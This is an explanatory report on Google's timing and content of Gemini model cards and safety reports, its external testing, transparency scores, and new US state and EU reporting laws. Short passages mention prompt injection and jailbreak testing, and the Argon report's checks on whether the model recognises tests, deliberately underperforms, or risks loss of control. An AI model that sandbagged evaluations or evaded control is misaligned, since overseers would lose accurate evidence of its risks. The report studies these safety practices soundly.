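The first two requests would make a breach easier to prove. If deployment had a fixed meaning and the report had a due date, outsiders could check compliance by comparing dates. The demand for exact timings also turned out to be a good one.

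Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Google also said it had shared 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME did not report when the other testers had access.

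This admission damages Google's position more than the late card does. When outsiders test a model before release, the developer can still fix the problems they find privately or hold the model back. Once the model is public, outsiders can only report risks that users already face. Google was in a hurry to reach the public, writing on X days after the launch that it wanted to get 2.5 Pro "into more people's hands asap".

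This is still not a clear breach of the Seoul text. Paragraph I leaves companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and does not require them before release. UK AISI is also not Google's "home government" body, because the text defines that term by the location of a company's headquarters. Google's headquarters are in the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. It is not known whether a US government body tested 2.5 Pro. Google did not mention one to TIME, and Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

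Late access was also a wider problem. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Google DeepMind signed a broader research agreement with UK AISI in December 2025. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which announced the agreement, says the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but does not specify whether that testing takes place before release.

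Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because the laboratory was close by. The letter does not mention 2.0 Flash, but by the signatories' definition of deployment, Google deployed that model on 11 December 2024 and took 125 days to publish its card, more than five times as long as it took for 2.5 Pro.

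## Were later Gemini models documented on time, and does the law now require it?

Google has mostly published model cards on time since Gemini 3 Pro, which it released on 18 November 2025, with the possible exception of Gemini 4 Carbon. California now requires a public safety report at release for the largest models, while the European Union requires a report mainly for its regulator. Probably neither rule would have required Google to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.0 Flash by 5 February 2025, even if both had been in force.

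### When the cards appeared

Google DeepMind's index of model cards is a poor record of when cards were first published, because it can show the date of the latest update. It now gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card came out on 16 April. Still, a card listed with its model's launch date must have existed by that day.

| Model | First public access | First model card | First dangerous capability results |
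|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November | Separate report, exact day unclear |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | By 13 August | In the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 | By 13 October | Report dated October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected users only | Not in the index after an update on 5 November | Some cybersecurity scores at launch |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

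Gemini 3.6 Flash was also documented on time. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reported its launch on 21 July, the date the index gives for its card. Google was updating its Flash models every few weeks that summer, and Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* put the gap before 3.7 Flash at three weeks. Google was therefore publishing model cards on time under a much faster release schedule than in early 2025, when it had fallen behind.

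Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro even though it offered the model to developers as a preview. This is the clearest sign that its practice had changed. In spring 2025, Google could have argued that a card was due only at general availability, but by the Gemini 3 Pro release it evidently no longer followed that rule.

Google also began to discuss safety at launch, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post devoted to the subject, appeared on 13 October, the date of Argon's model card.

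Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to judge. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google gave it to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. Eight days later the index had a new entry for a different model but none for Carbon. Google published some safety results at launch, including a prompt injection benchmark on which no attack succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7% against Argon. It may also have put a card or report somewhere other than the index. By 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, Google had made Carbon, Neon and a third model, Hydrogen, available across its products, so many more people had a reason to want a card or report for Carbon.

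### What the newer documents contain

Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than in earlier cards, naming training data, distribution and intended uses. The recent cards also have entries for "model dependencies" and for any hardware or software a user needs. These closely match the headings of a documentation form that the EU published with its code of practice in July 2025. The law seems a likely reason for the changes, though Google doesn't give it as one.

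More importantly, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) adds the results of tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, which the 2.0 Flash card left out. Its table gives outcomes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research and misalignment. The model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels and none of the "tracked" levels, a further set of thresholds in the April 2026 version of the framework.

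It did reach two of the lower alert thresholds, one for cyberattacks and one for weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got "accurate and actionable information" covering every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it to some of the details. Readers can dispute that judgement, which they could not do with the 2.0 Flash card.

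The 3.7 Flash card also briefly covers human red-teaming. Google reports, without giving figures, that the model met its launch thresholds for child safety and performed similarly to or better than 3.6 Flash on its content policies. As in April 2025, Google gives automated safety results only as changes from an earlier model, such as a rise of 1.17 percentage points in violations on text prompts.

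For many other topics, including training data, architecture, safety policies and acceptable use, the 3.7 Flash card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card. This is reasonable because Google built 3.7 Flash directly on 3.6 Flash, but anyone who wants to know about the training data of the next model, 3.8 Flash, has to go to the 3.7 Flash card and then to the 3.6 Flash card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) shows how this approach can weaken the safety evidence. The card has no table of dangerous capability results, and Google relies on the 3.7 Flash results instead. Google says its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or material increase in performance in the areas the framework covers, but it doesn't publish those assessments in the card.

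In 2025, Google argued that it could rely on an older model's tests. That argument doesn't work for 3.8 Flash on weapons or cyberattacks, because it required the older model to be below the alert thresholds, and 3.7 Flash had already crossed both. The claim that 3.8 Flash was no more dangerous therefore depends on the unpublished assessments. Google was also promoting the model for its improved software engineering, which doesn't necessarily make it better at hacking but is a good reason to want to see the results.

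In the same card, Google plays down a large regression. Violations in the multilingual safety test rose by 5.4 percentage points, which Google describes as "regressed slightly". Its reviewers found that the flagged failures were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, which is somewhat reassuring. But the card doesn't give the underlying rate, so a developer with customers in Brazil or Indonesia can't tell whether "slightly" is fair.

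Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, and its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone is about twice as long as the whole 2.0 Flash card. It has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers how well Google's safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them), and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them. The 2.0 Flash card included none of this.

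The Argon report also covers loss of control, the risk that people could no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although the model was automating some parts of it.

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its model cards summarise the full results in its safety reports. The 3.7 Flash card, for example, links to a separate framework report.

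### How outsiders score Google's disclosure

Google's transparency score in the most detailed independent assessment is mediocre. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how a company built its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 40.69. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, far below IBM at 95. Google's score had fallen by six points since 2024, but the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators since then, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Google disclosed less. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

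Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives item-by-item marks for the submission on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google prepared itself. Google earned 8 of the 34 points for information about the data, computing power and other resources behind the model. It received a point for publishing capability results but none for risk results. The graders accepted that Google had reported on the four risk areas in its framework, but objected that it gave only broad safety figures for its six categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment.

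Both of those indicators measure whether the company disclosed its results "concurrent with release". The graders didn't mention in their comments that the first 2.5 Pro card was 22 days late, and Google got the capability point anyway. The index is therefore better evidence of how much Google publishes than of how promptly.

The submission also helps explain a dispute over outside testing. Google told the Stanford team that external testers get access "before the model is generally available", and that a government body was among the groups that tested the trained model. Google later admitted that the UK AI Security Institute received 2.5 Pro only after the public release in March. Both statements can be true, because the model did not become generally available until June. Readers unfamiliar with Google's release stages would probably have assumed that the testing came before the public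 could use the model.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, assessed Google more favorably in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers. It rated Google's reporting of biological and chemical tests for 2.5 Pro, which included numerical results, as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus "high", while DeepSeek had published no such reporting for its R1 model. The comparison dates from July 2025, after Google had filled the gaps in its first card. Neither assessment covers Gemini 3 or 4, so Google might score better for its longer 2026 reports.

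### What the law now requires

No law required Google to publish a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model. California, the EU and New York have since adopted rules on safety reports, which differ most in who can read the reports.

| Rule | Models covered by the safety report | Deadline | Public? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Release | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
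| EU AI Act and code of practice | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Regulator gets the report; public summary only where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Release | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

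California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to banning late model cards. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, as Google does, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card with this information meets the requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

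SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Google wrote the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework as voluntary ones, so the law gives those commitments more force than they had in early 2025.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might argue that an "experimental" release isn't a deployment because it gathers feedback. That argument would be weak for a model that every user of the Gemini app can select from a menu, though no court seems to have considered it.

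A small audience doesn't by itself exempt a model from the reporting requirement. If Carbon is above the threshold and the cyber defenders were using it for real work, Google had to publish a report by 28 October. The missing entry in the index doesn't show that Google broke the law, because the law doesn't require companies to list their reports there.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and to give businesses that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which Google signed, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report for each model with systemic risk, and publish a summarised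 version only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The title of the Argon report is very close to the code's term for these reports, so Google may have written it partly with the code in mind.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act adds a state office to oversee developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. That same month, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order can't repeal them.

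### Whether these rules would have covered Gemini 2.0 Flash

If all three rules had been fully in force when Google released 2.0 Flash, the California and New York laws would have required a public report only if Google had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. In that case, the report would have been due by 5 February 2025 at the latest, and probably by 30 January, when Google switched the Gemini app to the model. Otherwise, Google could have published the card in April, or not at all, without breaking either law.

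Google has not disclosed the figure for 2.0 Flash. It refused to give the Stanford team the figure for 2.5 Pro, arguing that disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help attackers work out how the model was built. 2.0 Flash was probably below the threshold because it was a fast, cheap model, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Even if the model had been above SB 53's threshold, the required report would have differed greatly from the card Google published. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill more than 50 people. Google would have had to summarise the framework results it left out of the card, but it could have omitted the rise in violations on image prompts, information that was more useful to most developers.

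The answer for the EU depends less on computing power. The EU's systemic risk threshold is ten times lower, so 2.0 Flash is more likely to have crossed it. If it did, Google would have had to send a full report to the AI Office, but not necessarily publish it. Google would also have had to inform businesses that build on the model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A European developer planning to use 2.0 Flash in a product could therefore have expected documentation of its limits in February, perhaps privately, while everyone else waited until April.

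Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, before the model had to comply with the EU rules. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Google has its own objection to such thresholds. It told the Stanford team that computing power "may be an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. This is a good point, but it also supports covering more models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, another of Google's cheaper models, reached the alert threshold for weapons. If Google trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone.
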